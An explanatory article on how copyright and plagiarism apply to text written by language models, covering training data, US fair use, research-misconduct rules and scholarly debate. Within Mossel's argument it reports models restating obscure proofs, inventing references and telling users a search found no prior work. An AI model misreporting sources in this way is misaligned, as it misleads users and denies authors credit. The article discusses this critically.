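# Copyright and plagiarism in text written by language models

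## How machine-written text, copyright and plagiarism relate

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. A company trains it on an enormous collection of human writing, much of it under copyright, and the model's output doesn't automatically identify whose work shaped it. Two sets of rules apply to such text. Copyright law lets the owner of a piece of writing control who copies it, even when the copier names the author. Norms against plagiarism require writers to credit the words and ideas they take from others, including those that no one owns. People often treat the two as the same, which causes much of the confusion about machine-written text.

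An early customer of GPT-3, the model that the US company OpenAI opened to selected users in July 2020, feared copyright claims if it reproduced long passages from its training text "without us knowing". The customer raised this in *Copyright concerns*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that was last active in April 2022. The customer's team had run five to ten outputs through plagiarism checkers, which flagged nothing. The customer recognised that the sample was too small to settle much, and asked whether copying became more likely when the model's randomness was set to zero or when the prompt itself came from the training text. Nobody in the thread had figures. A lawyer replied, correctly, that copyright and plagiarism are separate things. The team's test was therefore a poor guide to either, because plagiarism checkers look for matching wording, which doesn't always infringe copyright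 and isn't present in all plagiarism.

In *Plagiarism in the age of massive Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT-3)*, Dehouche (2021) used AI Dungeon, an online text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, to generate three texts: a student essay on Japanese business networks, a speech introducing marketing to first-year students, and an opinion piece on risk in the style of the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Dehouche had the model replace about one sentence in ten because it was too repetitive or nonsensical. An online plagiarism checker rated all three texts original.

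Dehouche listed four possible authors for the essay: the person who wrote the prompt, OpenAI, the companies selling access, and the unidentifiable writers from whose work GPT-3 had learned. Dehouche did not choose among them, but concluded that the old concept of plagiarism as presenting others' work as one's own looks "rather inadequate" when a program has recombined the work of an enormous number of people.

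There is little evidence for that. One checker found no match for three texts in whatever it searched, which doesn't show whether a source existed. The Taleb imitation suggests the opposite. It uses "skin in the game" and the "Black Swan", concepts that any reader of Taleb would recognise, so at least one of the "others" was easy to name.

### How GPT-3 learned and how it writes

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from five collections. OpenAI deliberately drew more heavily on the collections it considered better. The shares below are rounded.

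| Collection | Contents | Share of training text | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | Web pages from a non-profit's crawl of the internet | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | Books | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | Books | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | English-language encyclopedia articles | 3% | 3.4 |

The model was trained on a typical Wikipedia article more than three times, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. Outsiders cannot check which books it was trained on. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI had not released either book collection.

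Training works as follows. The program takes a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It compares those probabilities with the token that really does come next, then slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the real token would have scored higher. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these weights. Written out for a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $\theta$, training lowers the quantity

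$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token in light of the tokens before it. Authors' names enter the formula only as more tokens to predict. An adjustment prompted by a novel and an adjustment prompted by an encyclopedia article land on the same weights and add up, and nothing in the procedure tags a weight with the document that moved it.

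To write text, the model uses the same machinery to compute probabilities for the next token. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next prediction. A setting called temperature controls the randomness that the forum customer wanted to turn down. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token. The model doesn't look up a document at any point. If it has memorized a passage, as happens with some training texts, it generates that passage in the same way as any other text, and the result looks no different.

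Mossel (2026) remarks in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that a model's decoder "produces tokens, not citations". *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods for reconstructing the sources afterwards and called the problem largely unsolved. One method is to search the training text for passages that resemble an output, but resemblance does not show that the model drew on them. Another is to estimate how the output would have changed if a given document had been missing from training, but the documents ranked highest may look unrelated to what the model wrote. Both methods require access to the training text, which commercial services do not disclose.

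Many current systems can also search the web and link to the pages they retrieve, though Wührl and colleagues caution that the generated text may misrepresent those pages. Text generated from the model's weights alone still comes without a source.

### What copyright covers

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes down an original work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* defines a work as original if a human author created it without copying and it shows at least a small amount of creativity. Titles, names, short phrases and bare lists of ingredients are not creative enough to qualify. For recent works by individual authors, copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years.

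Copyright gives its owner a set of exclusive rights. The two that matter most for machine-written text are the rights to reproduce the work and to prepare derivative works, such as a translation or a sequel. The owner, or rightsholder, is not always the author. An employer owns what employees write as part of their jobs, and writers often sign their rights over to publishers.

These rights cover only expression, which means the wording and the author's own selection and arrangement of material. Anyone may use the ideas, facts, methods and discoveries. If a historian finds out why a bank failed, she owns the paragraphs she wrote about it, but others may give the same explanation in their own words. The line is harder to draw in fiction, where a detailed plot can count as expression but a bare premise cannot.

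To win a copyright case in the United States, a rightsholder has to show that the defendant copied the original and that the result is substantially similar to it. Wührl and colleagues cite a definition of substantial similarity as two works being so alike in their protected elements that one infringes the other, and add that it is hard to apply. Because copying is required, two poets who independently write the same line do not infringe each other's copyright. Independent creation looks like a doubtful defence for someone whose text came from a model trained on the book it resembles, even if that person never opened the book.

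The GPT-3 customer could be sued for copyright infringement. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Can I Use Someone Else's Work?* warns that the owner of a work may bring an infringement action against anyone who uses it without authorization. Under US law, people can still be liable if they didn't know they were copying, though their ignorance can reduce the damages. The owner of a US work must apply to register it before suing.

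Being sued is not the same as losing. The main US defence is fair use, which Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act, *Limitations on exclusive rights*. It permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and it directs courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work, where factual writing generally gets less protection than fiction;
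3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

No formula combines the four fair use factors. The U.S. Copyright Office's 1999 circular *Fair Use* states that no specific number of words is safe to take. Suppose the customer's product had put two paragraphs of a magazine essay into an advertisement. The commercial purpose and the creative character of the essay would both count against the customer. The amount taken might count either way, depending on the length of the essay and whether those paragraphs were its most important part. The effect on the market would favor the customer, because few readers would skip the magazine after seeing the advertisement. Lawyers could argue for either side. Fair use is a US doctrine, and other countries have their own exceptions.

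### What plagiarism is and who punishes it

Wührl and colleagues adopt a definition of plagiarism as using someone else's intellectual product, such as texts, ideas or results, and thereby implying it is one's own. The wrong is the false impression, which is why the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner treated plagiarism as a kind of fraud. Plagiarism covers ideas, which copyright does not protect. Whether something is plagiarism also depends on what readers expect. Writers don't usually cite a source for the boiling point of water, and a claim that needed a footnote when it was new may need none once everyone in the field knows it.

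Expectations also differ by profession. Lawyers treat copying from one another's documents as a matter of professional conduct and have their own norms for it. Journalists pick up ideas that have appeared elsewhere, and it is not always clear when they should credit the source. Computer scientists are stricter about ideas. Their main professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery, counts it as plagiarism to run existing work through an automated rephrasing tool and present the result as one's own without attribution.

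In most of these settings, an institution with power over the writer's career enforces the rules. A school can fail or expel a student, a journal can retract an article, and a newspaper can dismiss a reporter. The person whose work was taken may complain but usually has no claim to money.

The US government regulates plagiarism in research that it funds and defines it precisely. Under *42 C.F.R. § 93.227*, plagiarism is appropriating another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". It includes copying sentences and paragraphs nearly word for word in a way that materially misleads readers about who contributed what. It excludes stock phrases for a common method, reuse of one's own earlier work, and credit disputes between former collaborators. The Department of Health and Human Services revised the surrounding rules in *Public Health Service Policies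 on Research Misconduct* (2024), and they have applied in full since January 2026. Institutions that receive the department's research funding must have a procedure for handling allegations and investigate when the evidence warrants it.

Unlike copyright infringement, misconduct under these rules requires fault. As Bloomberg Law explained in *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*, the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and "recklessly" means with indifference to a known risk of plagiarism, fabrication or falsification. A scientist who unknowingly publishes a paragraph that a model took from someone else's paper may therefore infringe copyright without committing misconduct. That excuse may weaken as more researchers learn that models reproduce other people's work, because a failure to check will look more like indifference to a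 known risk.

Federal penalties for research misconduct have become milder in one respect. The law firm Cohen Seglias noted in *New HHS Research Misconduct Rules Bring Seismic Changes* that suspension and debarment, which cut a person off from federal funding, no longer follow directly from a finding of misconduct. A university can still dismiss the researcher.

### Four combinations

Infringement and plagiarism are separate questions about the same text, so there are four possible answers. The table gives an everyday case of each.

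| | Gives the credit that readers expect | Leaves out credit that readers expect |
|---|---|---|
| **Infringes copyright** | A teacher scans a current textbook, names its author on the first page and posts the whole book on the open web. | A blogger publishes another writer's article under the blogger's own name. |
| **Does not infringe** | A student reviews a novel, quotes two sentences from it and cites them. | A student restates a historian's new argument in fresh words and cites nobody. |

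The teacher's case surprises people most, because the teacher has been honest. But the rightsholder controls copying, and an honest label does not undo the copying. Smaller changes to the facts do matter. A University of Oregon library guide considers a professor who puts one chapter of a factual book on a library system open only to registered borrowers, naming the author and publisher, and concludes that this is fair use. The guide counts the acknowledgement in the professor's favour, along with the limited access, the factual content and the small amount taken. Without those other facts, the acknowledgement would add little to the case for fair use.

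The blogger takes protected wording without permission and, in the same act, misleads readers about who wrote it. The same can happen when a model outputs a memorized article and the user publishes it under their own name, which is what the forum customer feared.

The case of the uncredited historian is harder to deal with, because the student took an idea, which nobody owns, and a checker that compares wording will find nothing. Word-for-word copying can also belong in this cell. The US copyright on everything published before 1931 has expired, so a contestant who enters a page from a 1920 novel in a short-story competition clearly plagiarises but infringes no copyright. Dehouche's Taleb imitation belongs here too if someone publishes it as their own thinking, since copyright doesn't cover a writer's style or concepts.

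Mossel, a mathematician, thinks this is how language models do the most damage in science. A researcher asks a model for a proof, and the model restates one from an obscure paper and, when asked, reports that a search found nothing similar. The researcher then announces the result as new. Mossel calls the misattribution "laundered through the user". This is plausible, but Mossel does not measure how often it happens. Mossel cites experiments in which models reproduced training text verbatim and expects the same to hold for ideas.

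The student reviewer breaks neither copyright law nor the rules against plagiarism, and the same is probably true of much ordinary machine writing. A letter asking a landlord to fix the boiler, for example, consists of stock phrases and facts the tenant supplied. It copies nobody's protected expression, and no reader expects it to cite sources.

Crediting a source does not cure copyright infringement. The Copyright Office wrote in its 1999 circular that acknowledging the source "does not substitute for obtaining permission". If a chatbot reproduced a whole poem and correctly named the poet, that would solve the plagiarism problem but not the copyright problem. Disclosing the machine's part is honest about the tool, but it does even less than giving credit because it names none of the writers whose work the tool learned from. In the GPT-3 years, for example, OpenAI's *Sharing & publication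 policy* offered customers stock wording in which the author stated that GPT-3 had generated part of the text and took ultimate responsibility for the result.

The absence of a general law against plagiarism does not excuse it either. US law gives authors only narrow rights to be named (many other countries give them more), so a writer whose ideas appear uncredited in a machine-written report may have no legal claim. The report's author can still lose a degree, a job or a reputation. Wührl and colleagues think most users would like to avoid plagiarism but currently can't, because they are not shown the sources of text that a model generates from its weights. That is a strong argument for leniency towards users who checked and found nothing, but a weak one for users who never checked.

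The remedies can also conflict. A developer can reduce the risk and potential cost of being sued and held liable by filtering out word-for-word matches and having the model rephrase them. But rephrasing hides the source, and the rephrased text is still plagiarism by the Association for Computing Machinery's standard.

### The main views

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what should follow for machine-written text. The main positions are these:

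- Copyright should go on ignoring credit, and schools, publishers and professions should punish plagiarism where their members object to it.
- Uncredited machine text wrongs the people whose work it reuses, and Mossel calls it "automated plagiarism" because it arises from how models generate text, whatever the user intends.
- The concept of plagiarism itself needs revising, as Dehouche argues, because it assumes sources that someone could name.
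- Training on protected works is fair use, as US developers argue, so any infringement has to be found in particular outputs.
- Training itself requires permission, as many rightsholders argue, and floods of competing machine text harm their market even when no output copies anything.
- Creators, users and companies should negotiate, one kind of use at a time, what models must credit and how, which is the proposal of Wührl and colleagues.

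## The case for leaving credit to social norms

Some legal scholars want the law to stay out of plagiarism, and they don't think machine-written text changes that. Most of them agree that plagiarism is wrong. But they think schools, journals and employers can judge it better than courts, and that a law broad enough to punish it would do more harm than plagiarism does.

### Fraud on the reader

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, rejected the comparison between plagiarism and theft in *The Truth about Plagiarism* (2003). A car thief leaves the owner without a car, but a writer whose passage is copied still has the book. The plagiarist gains an undeserved reputation, and Posner thought the real victims were the competitors who did their own work.

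Posner gave a fuller definition in *The Little Book of Plagiarism* (2007). The law professor Brian Frye criticised it at length before turning to AI. Frye's *Plagiarism is Not a Crime* (2016) quotes Posner as defining plagiarism as unauthorized copying that the copier claims as original, "whether deliberately or carelessly". The claim must also cause the audience to act differently than if it knew the truth, a condition lawyers call reliance. One of Posner's examples is a reader who buys a book without knowing that much of it comes from another writer's book, and who would have bought that other book if they had known.

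People tolerate some false bylines because readers don't rely on them. American judges often sign opinions that their law clerks drafted. A lawyer who cites such an opinion relies on the court having adopted it, and would cite it the same way after learning which clerk wrote it. Judges also don't compete for credit as original thinkers. Posner observed that they try to hide their originality and like to present themselves as merely passing on rules that others laid down. When a law student hands in a paper that a friend drafted, the name on it is equally false, but the professor relies on it because the grade should measure what the student can do.

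This test suits machine-written text because it doesn't require anyone to find the source. If a student submits a chatbot's essay, the professor is misled about the student's ability even if no one can trace any of its ideas to an earlier writer. An account of plagiarism as theft would have trouble explaining this case, because theft requires an owner. The word "carelessly" also covers users who sign a machine's text without checking where its ideas came from. The tenant's letter about the boiler isn't plagiarism under this test, because the landlord doesn't care who wrote it.

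It is harder to accuse the chatbot itself of plagiarism. Posner thought it absurd to criticise history textbook writers for not documenting the ideas they borrow, because they don't claim to be original. Few people who ask a chatbot about the French Revolution take the answer for new research either. The false claim to originality usually starts when a person puts their own name on the answer.

Frye calls the argument from reliance circular. Readers assume that an uncredited idea is the writer's own only because a norm requires writers to credit the ideas they borrow. Without the norm, readers wouldn't assume this, so uncredited ideas wouldn't mislead them. He gives the example of journalism, where the norms in practice require credit for borrowed wording but not for borrowed ideas. Newspaper readers therefore assume that the wording is the reporter's, but not that the ideas are.

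The objection holds for most book buyers, but not for professors or hiring committees. They want to know who can do the work, and would even if no norm about credit had ever existed. Reliance is therefore a strong reason to punish plagiarism where people are being assessed, and a weaker one elsewhere. This fits Posner's view that plagiarism by students and professors is the most serious kind.

Frye and Posner also disagree less about students than it seems. Frye would still have schools punish cheating, but he opposes punishing students for "patch writing", the writing scholar Rebecca Moore Howard's term for copying a source and then changing its words and grammar. He thinks students learn to write that way. A student who has a chatbot write the whole essay gets none of that practice.

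### Why not make it illegal?

Posner wanted to keep the sanctions informal, partly because a single act of plagiarism usually does little or no harm. He also worried that ideas would spread more slowly if writers risked ostracism whenever they failed to credit an originator who may be forgotten or unknown. In 2003 he wanted to confine the word "plagiarism" to literal, deceptive copying and treat other failures to give credit as minor. This definition leaves a gap for machine-written text, because a model can reword nearly anything. A user who has a model reword someone else's argument and publishes it without credit commits a minor offence at most.

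A second reason to keep the law out is that laws against taking intangible property generally need the support of social norms to be effective, as Green (2002) argued in *Plagiarism, Norms, and the Limits of Theft Law*. Green found it paradoxical that communities treat the rule against plagiarism as law, calling violations "theft" and "larceny", even though it mostly isn't law. Meanwhile, many people regard many actual intellectual property laws as illegitimate and ignore them. People who would never think of stealing a book from a shop were downloading pirated music without a qualm. Green's explanation is that these laws lacked the support of social norms.

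If Green is right, a statute against plagiarism would add little in universities, where people already treat the rule as binding. Outside universities, where many people don't care about credit, the statute might work no better than the laws against downloading music.

Informal punishment can also be severe. An infringer pays damages and the matter ends, but Frye notes that a plagiarist's reputation may never recover. Future of Citizenship's newsletter post *Stop Plagiarizing Claude* describes a lawyer who secretly co-wrote an article with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a reputable online law journal. When people found out, the lawyer faced a "torrent of criticism", and people began to doubt the authenticity of the lawyer's other recent articles. Nobody had to identify an author whose work Claude had used. Readers objected to the concealment, as Posner's account would predict.

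Reputational punishment is also uneven. According to Frye, the historians Stephen Ambrose and Doris Kearns Goodwin and the law professors Charles Ogletree and Laurence Tribe blamed inadvertent error when critics accused them of plagiarism. They were publicly embarrassed but kept their careers, while less prominent scholars have lost jobs. A court would at least have to hear evidence and apply the same rule to both groups, though famous defendants can afford better lawyers.

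### What Lemley and Ouellette say about AI

Lemley and Ouellette (2025), two professors at Stanford Law School, make the fullest version of this case for machine-written text in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*. They think critics who call generative AI a "plagiarism machine" may be right, though not in the sense the critics mean. Lemley and Ouellette argue that AI outputs rarely copy protected expression, but that the ideas in them have sources the model is bad at identifying. As a result, students, professors, lawyers and journalists who use it often pass off someone else's work as their own, whether or not they know it.

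Lemley and Ouellette separate three problems that people tend to run together. The examples here are invented.

| Problem | What the rule protects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | The economic incentive to create new works | A user posts a chatbot's near-copy of a magazine article. |
| Plagiarism | Honesty about where material came from | A user publishes a historian's argument, which a chatbot restated without naming her. |
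| Bad scholarly practice | The quality of research | A user cites a paper on a chatbot's word without reading it. |

Lemley and Ouellette want to address each problem separately. The user in the last row may have credited the right person and copied nothing, but has still done poor research.

Supporters of leaving credit to social norms argue that intellectual property law isn't meant to punish every act of free-riding, and that copyright has limits for good reasons. They understand why people want to extend copyright to copying without credit, since it feels wrong. But copyright restricts readers and later writers in order to encourage new work, and any further restriction needs to bring enough new work to justify the added burden on them.

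A legal right to credit that worked against AI would have to cover ideas, a very large extension of the law, because ideas are most of what a model passes on. Courts would have to decide who first had an idea, and if the new right worked like copyright, people could be liable for repeating an idea they had forgotten hearing in a lecture. The right might also be unconstitutional in the United States. As Frye notes, the Supreme Court has said that copyright is compatible with free speech partly because it leaves facts and ideas free. In *Dastar* (2003), the Court also refused to let trademark law serve as a general rule against plagiarism.

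A publisher that owned the right to credit along with the copyright could license an author's work to an AI company and waive the credit as part of the deal, so the author would gain nothing.

For these reasons Lemley and Ouellette would leave plagiarism to professional norms and academic sanctions, but they want stricter norms for people who use AI. They consider disclosing the use of AI insufficient because it gives no credit to the people whose ideas the model returned. A disclosure rule also treats an author who had a chatbot fix typos like one who had it supply the thesis and most of the text. They would expect writers to make a good-faith effort to find the underlying sources. They consider it bad academic practice to skip that search, whether or not it is plagiarism to declare that "AI came up with my ideas".

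Norms have the advantage that a profession can revise them without waiting for a legislature. *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (Kerr, 2026) shows this happening. Orin Kerr, a law professor, had an AI compare two transcripts of Aaron Burr's 1807 treason trial, then asked on a widely read legal blog whether to publish the result and whether to call himself its author, co-author or "just a prompter". It is good that he could raise this openly, but in April 2026 an experienced academic still had no settled rule to follow.

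The question is becoming more common. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026) gives results from Julian Nyarko, who ran articles from top law reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 9 of 273 articles (3.3%) in 2025 and 25 of 165 (15.2%) in 2026. Only nine of the 25 seemed to have more than 5% of their words from AI. Pangram's results don't show whether the author then looked for the sources of those words, which is what Lemley and Ouellette care about.

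### Frye's objection to the norms themselves

In *Aspirational Attribution*, Frye (2026) agrees that plagiarism should not be illegal, but doubts that universities should punish it either. He answers Lemley and Ouellette as a consequentialist, someone who thinks a rule is justified only if it has good results. As he describes their position, they defend the norms because credit encourages scholars to write more and because authors and readers deserve it. He finds no evidence for the first claim in their essay. He says he has no answer to the second if it means that scholars simply deserve to own ideas, because no facts about results could settle that.

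He then tries to explain why academics believe so firmly in the norms. Academics earn little from royalties and care more about their ideas and reputations, so they want to own ideas. Copyright doesn't let them, but they can ruin the career of anyone who uses an idea without naming its originator. This gives originators a claim on everyone who uses the idea, and Frye regards that claim as a form of property. Frye (2020) had made the same argument more playfully in *Plagiarize This Paper*: "Copyright says you can't own an idea, which is a bummer." In Techdirt's *Plagiarism Is Fine*, he calls the people who enforce the norms "intellectual landlords" who demand rent in the form of attribution.

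Frye is right that the norms go beyond copyright, but comparing them to property exaggerates what they do. Unlike landlords, who can refuse to let people in, scholars cannot stop anyone from using, teaching or attacking their published ideas. They can ask only for a line of acknowledgement, which is a much smaller burden on the user than a licence fee. The penalty is the heavy burden, because losing a career over a missing footnote is out of proportion to the harm in most cases. That is a reason to reduce the penalty but keep the duty to acknowledge sources.

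Frye also says that the norms benefit established scholars at the expense of newcomers, and cites the sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 article on the "Matthew effect", the tendency for people who already have recognition to receive more of it. That is a fair criticism of how scholars hand out citations, but newcomers wouldn't necessarily do better if citation were voluntary. Frye himself calls it an open secret that certain prominent academics collect other people's ideas at conferences and quickly publish them without credit, and says that they rarely if ever face a formal accusation. Junior scholars whose ideas are taken this way need a stronger norm of giving credit.

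Frye's best argument against the proposal for AI is the practical question of how users are supposed to find the source of everything in a machine-written text. They could search for each passage, but any reader could do the same. He also thinks people should assume that an idea from a model belongs to nobody, because models mostly reproduce conventional wisdom.

In an earlier experiment, Frye (2023) published an article made up of his questions to ChatGPT and its replies, with no citations for the replies. The student editors added footnotes but admitted that they were unsure what to cite, asking "if everything is a source, how can one cite anything?" Many of the notes cite Frye's own earlier writing on similar subjects, so readers learn little from them about where ChatGPT got its answers.

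Still, the suggestion that readers could do the searching is a poor argument on Frye's own terms. If an article has five hundred readers and the search takes an hour, the writer can spend one hour to save readers up to five hundred. Frye conceded in 2016 that references often help the public by supporting claims and pointing to further reading, and called this the only plausible economic justification for the norms. He added that databases could already suggest references for any text automatically, which might make the duty to cite unnecessary. But suggesting related reading is easier than tracing a model's text to the documents that shaped it, a problem Wührl and colleagues consider largely unsolved.

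The assumption about conventional wisdom fails in the cases that matter most. A model can repeat an argument from a single obscure paper, as Mossel fears, or produce a new one, and users can't tell which without searching. It seems reasonable to expect a good-faith search when the idea is the work's main contribution, but excessive to expect one for every sentence of background.

### Does credit make people write?

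The law professor David Nimmer, whom Frye quotes, sums up the incentive argument by saying that in universities, "citing is paying". Novelists can sell books, but scholars write mostly for recognition, so Nimmer thinks they would have much less reason to write without credit. Thomas Mallon, who wrote a popular history of plagiarism, similarly claims that writers in general would write less, and worse, if their egos stopped mattering.

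Frye calls this speculation, and several observations support him. Most authors outside universities assume that facts and ideas are free to take, yet they keep finding facts and having ideas. Within universities, Frye says, most scholarship is never cited, so citations are an unreliable reward. Legal scholars also have to publish to get jobs, tenure, research funding and speaking invitations. He concludes that most of them would write about as much without a duty to cite.

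These arguments are open to objection. Many authors outside universities are paid, which could make up for missing credit. A prize that few people win can still motivate many, as lotteries do. Most of the rewards on Frye's list also depend on credit of another kind. A tenure committee, for example, promotes a candidate for work it believes the candidate did. Scholars may not need others to cite them, but they do need to stop others from claiming their work. Frye could reply that a dated publication already proves who came first. That protects a published article well, but it gives no protection to an idea someone mentions at a workshop, and little to one in a paper the committee has never seen.

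Some research suggests that creators care about credit. As Frye points out, Lemley wrote in 2015 that the law should give creators attribution rights if those rights are what motivates them, citing the legal scholar Jeanne Fromer's work on the psychology of creators. But people who value credit may write just as much without it. A good test would compare how much scholars wrote before and after their field tightened or relaxed its rules on credit, using a similar field whose rules didn't change as a control.

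Lemley and Ouellette object that Frye has not shown that the norms fail to increase scholarship. Frye concedes this but thinks defenders of the norms bear the burden of proof, because norms that have existed for some two thousand years should have left evidence if they worked. But even if the norms do work, evidence would be hard to find, because nearly every university shares them and there are few without them to compare.

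Defenders also argue that plagiarism does harm even when it doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to write. A commentary described in Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) argues that plagiarism erodes trust among scientists and misrepresents where research came from. For example, if five papers present the same borrowed idea as independent discoveries, readers will think it has more support than it does. Machines that reword text make this harm harder to notice.

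### When the copier is a company

Norms work best when people know each other and expect to meet again. Frye compares academics with stand-up comedians, who gossip about known joke thieves and avoid trying out new material in front of them. But an AI company can't lose a degree or be denied tenure, and it doesn't belong to the profession whose ideas its product passes on. Green's paradox has the same limit, since people treat the rule against plagiarism as binding "within the relevant communities", whereas most of the people who downloaded pirated music were not musicians.

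Norms can still affect a company through its customers. A university can punish a student who submits uncredited machine text, and it can refuse to buy a chatbot that doesn't show its sources. If enough customers refused, a company would have a commercial reason to show sources. But many customers want a finished report and don't care whose ideas are in it, so this pressure will be strong in universities and weak in most offices.

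Detection is another difficulty. Posner compared plagiarism to littering, which communities punish heavily partly because they rarely catch anyone. Suppose an uncredited idea is worth 1 to the person who takes it and the penalty for getting caught is 20. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2, which outweighs the gain. If rewording by a machine cuts that chance to one in a hundred, the expected penalty falls to 0.2. The penalty would then have to exceed 100 to deter the same person, but a university that already dismisses plagiarists has no harsher penalty to threaten. Harsher penalties would also fall on some users who didn't know they were copying.

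Those who favor norms can best reply that the company usually deceives no one. It sells text without claiming to have discovered what the text contains. The user who signs the text makes the false claim, and norms do apply to that user. If plagiarism is wrong only because it deceives readers, punishing users deals with it, and copyright still applies when the company copies protected wording. But neither remedy helps a historian whose argument reaches thousands of people through a chatbot, when most of them never publish any of it.

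## The case that uncredited machine text wrongs the original authors

In *Great Disappearance Acts*, a law article on AI search, Friedmann (2026) says most plagiarism has two victims, the deceived readers and the author who loses recognition as the source. The author's loss is the same whether or not the readers care who had the idea. Posner thought plagiarism was a fraud on readers. By that account, a chatbot does nothing wrong when it passes a historian's argument to people who only want an answer, but the historian may still feel wronged.

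Payment doesn't fully make up for missing credit. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence could pay writers without anyone tracing sentences back to them. But writers become known as experts only when people see their names on their work. Some academics might let AI search tools use their papers for free, as long as the tools cited them.

### Mossel's argument

Mossel starts from two accounts of what language models do. In one, they reason from everything they have absorbed to results that nobody had before. In the other, they retrieve other people's work and put it out again, often reworded. He thinks most people believe the first account, and that this belief leads researchers to publish plagiarism without knowing it. His argument has four steps:

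1. Models reproduce some of their training text word for word.
2. They probably do the same with proofs, research directions and ways of framing a problem, usually in new words.
3. They don't record their sources, and the references they give on request are often invented.
4. When the user asks about earlier work, the model reports that its search found none, and the user announces the result as new.

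Uncredited machine text can wrong the original authors even when nobody lies. Mossel grants that models rarely claim a discovery for themselves, and that the objection does not apply when they cite their sources correctly. He also expects deliberate abuse, such as someone telling an AI agent to combine the latest papers from a conference into a new submission.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, though that step is only Mossel's expectation. The fourth step ends with someone announcing an old result as new, which has happened in public. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the answers were already on the internet, and Weil's post has since disappeared.

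The false claim in October came from the person who described the results, though Olson blames the model for presenting the answers as its own. A month later, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke described similar work differently, listing ten Erdős problems for which GPT-5 had found published solutions that the main online index had missed. This kind of literature search is useful, and it returns credit to the people who solved the problems.

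### Why closed training data matters

Mossel would count a model's lemma as evidence of plagiarism if somebody can find a near-duplicate in the training data, and as evidence of reasoning if nobody can. Outsiders can't search the training data of the major commercial models. Even with access, they might miss a source that is in another language or formulated differently.

Mossel therefore thinks claims that a model reasoned its way to a new result fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. He wants anyone who makes such a claim to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and the full transcript of prompts and replies, which would show how much the human contributed. The data matters most, and he names IBM's Granite models as a notable exception to the usual secrecy.

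Popper's test is awkward for Mossel too. He expects automated plagiarism in much of the recent scientific literature, and no failed search can refute that, because the source might always be somewhere in the closed data. (He discloses that he used Claude and Gemini in writing his own paper.)

Individual cases are easier to settle, because one earlier paper with the same argument is enough to show that its author deserves a citation, even if the model never trained on it. Honest researchers who rediscover a result cite the earlier paper once they learn of it. Closed training data mostly prevents outsiders from finding out whether the model copied the argument or rediscovered it, which matters for the accusation of copying but much less for the author's claim to credit.

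Mossel also suggests comparing how well models answer long-settled questions and ones that researchers have only just settled, which might work as a test without the data. A large gap would suggest retrieval.

### What researchers have measured

In *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, Lee, Le and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure reuse beyond word-for-word copying. They chose GPT-2 because a public reconstruction of its training data exists. Of the 210,000 generated texts they examined, 120,000 came from GPT-2 in four sizes, and 90,000 came from three small versions that they had trained further on research abstracts, COVID-19 papers and patent claims.

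For each text, a search engine fetched the ten most similar training documents from a collection of 8 million web pages or from the specialised material. A second program then compared passages and sorted the matches into three types. Verbatim matches were exact copies. Paraphrases replaced words with synonyms or changed their order. "Idea" matches condensed or expanded a passage's main content. The table gives the share of texts with each type of match when the model chose each word from its 40 most likely candidates.

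| Model | Compared with | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 0.65% | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| COVID-19 version | COVID-19 papers | 0.46% | 5.48% | 4.85% |
| Patent version | Patent claims | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Abstracts version | Research abstracts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The COVID-19 papers resembled one another far more than the patents or abstracts did. When Lee and colleagues removed the most similar papers and retrained the model, it reworded its training text less often.

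They call their figures a lower bound because the program caught only 30% to 41% of idea matches on test material. It also raised false alarms. In a check by hand, 62% of the idea matches it flagged were right. Together, these rates suggest that 100 flagged matches correspond to roughly 150 to 200 real ones, so the figures are probably still too low.

But a match doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. One of the study's examples of paraphrase is the statement that cardiovascular disease raises the risk of severe COVID-19, a finding that belongs to no single paper. The verbatim matches included a newsletter sign-up notice that appeared almost 10,000 times in the training data. Lee and colleagues showed that GPT-2 reused more than exact wording, but not how often an author lost credit. They also warned that the results might not apply to GPT-3, let alone to the models of 2026. As Penn State's *Beyond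 memorization* notes, repeating the test on a newer model requires its developer to publish the training data.

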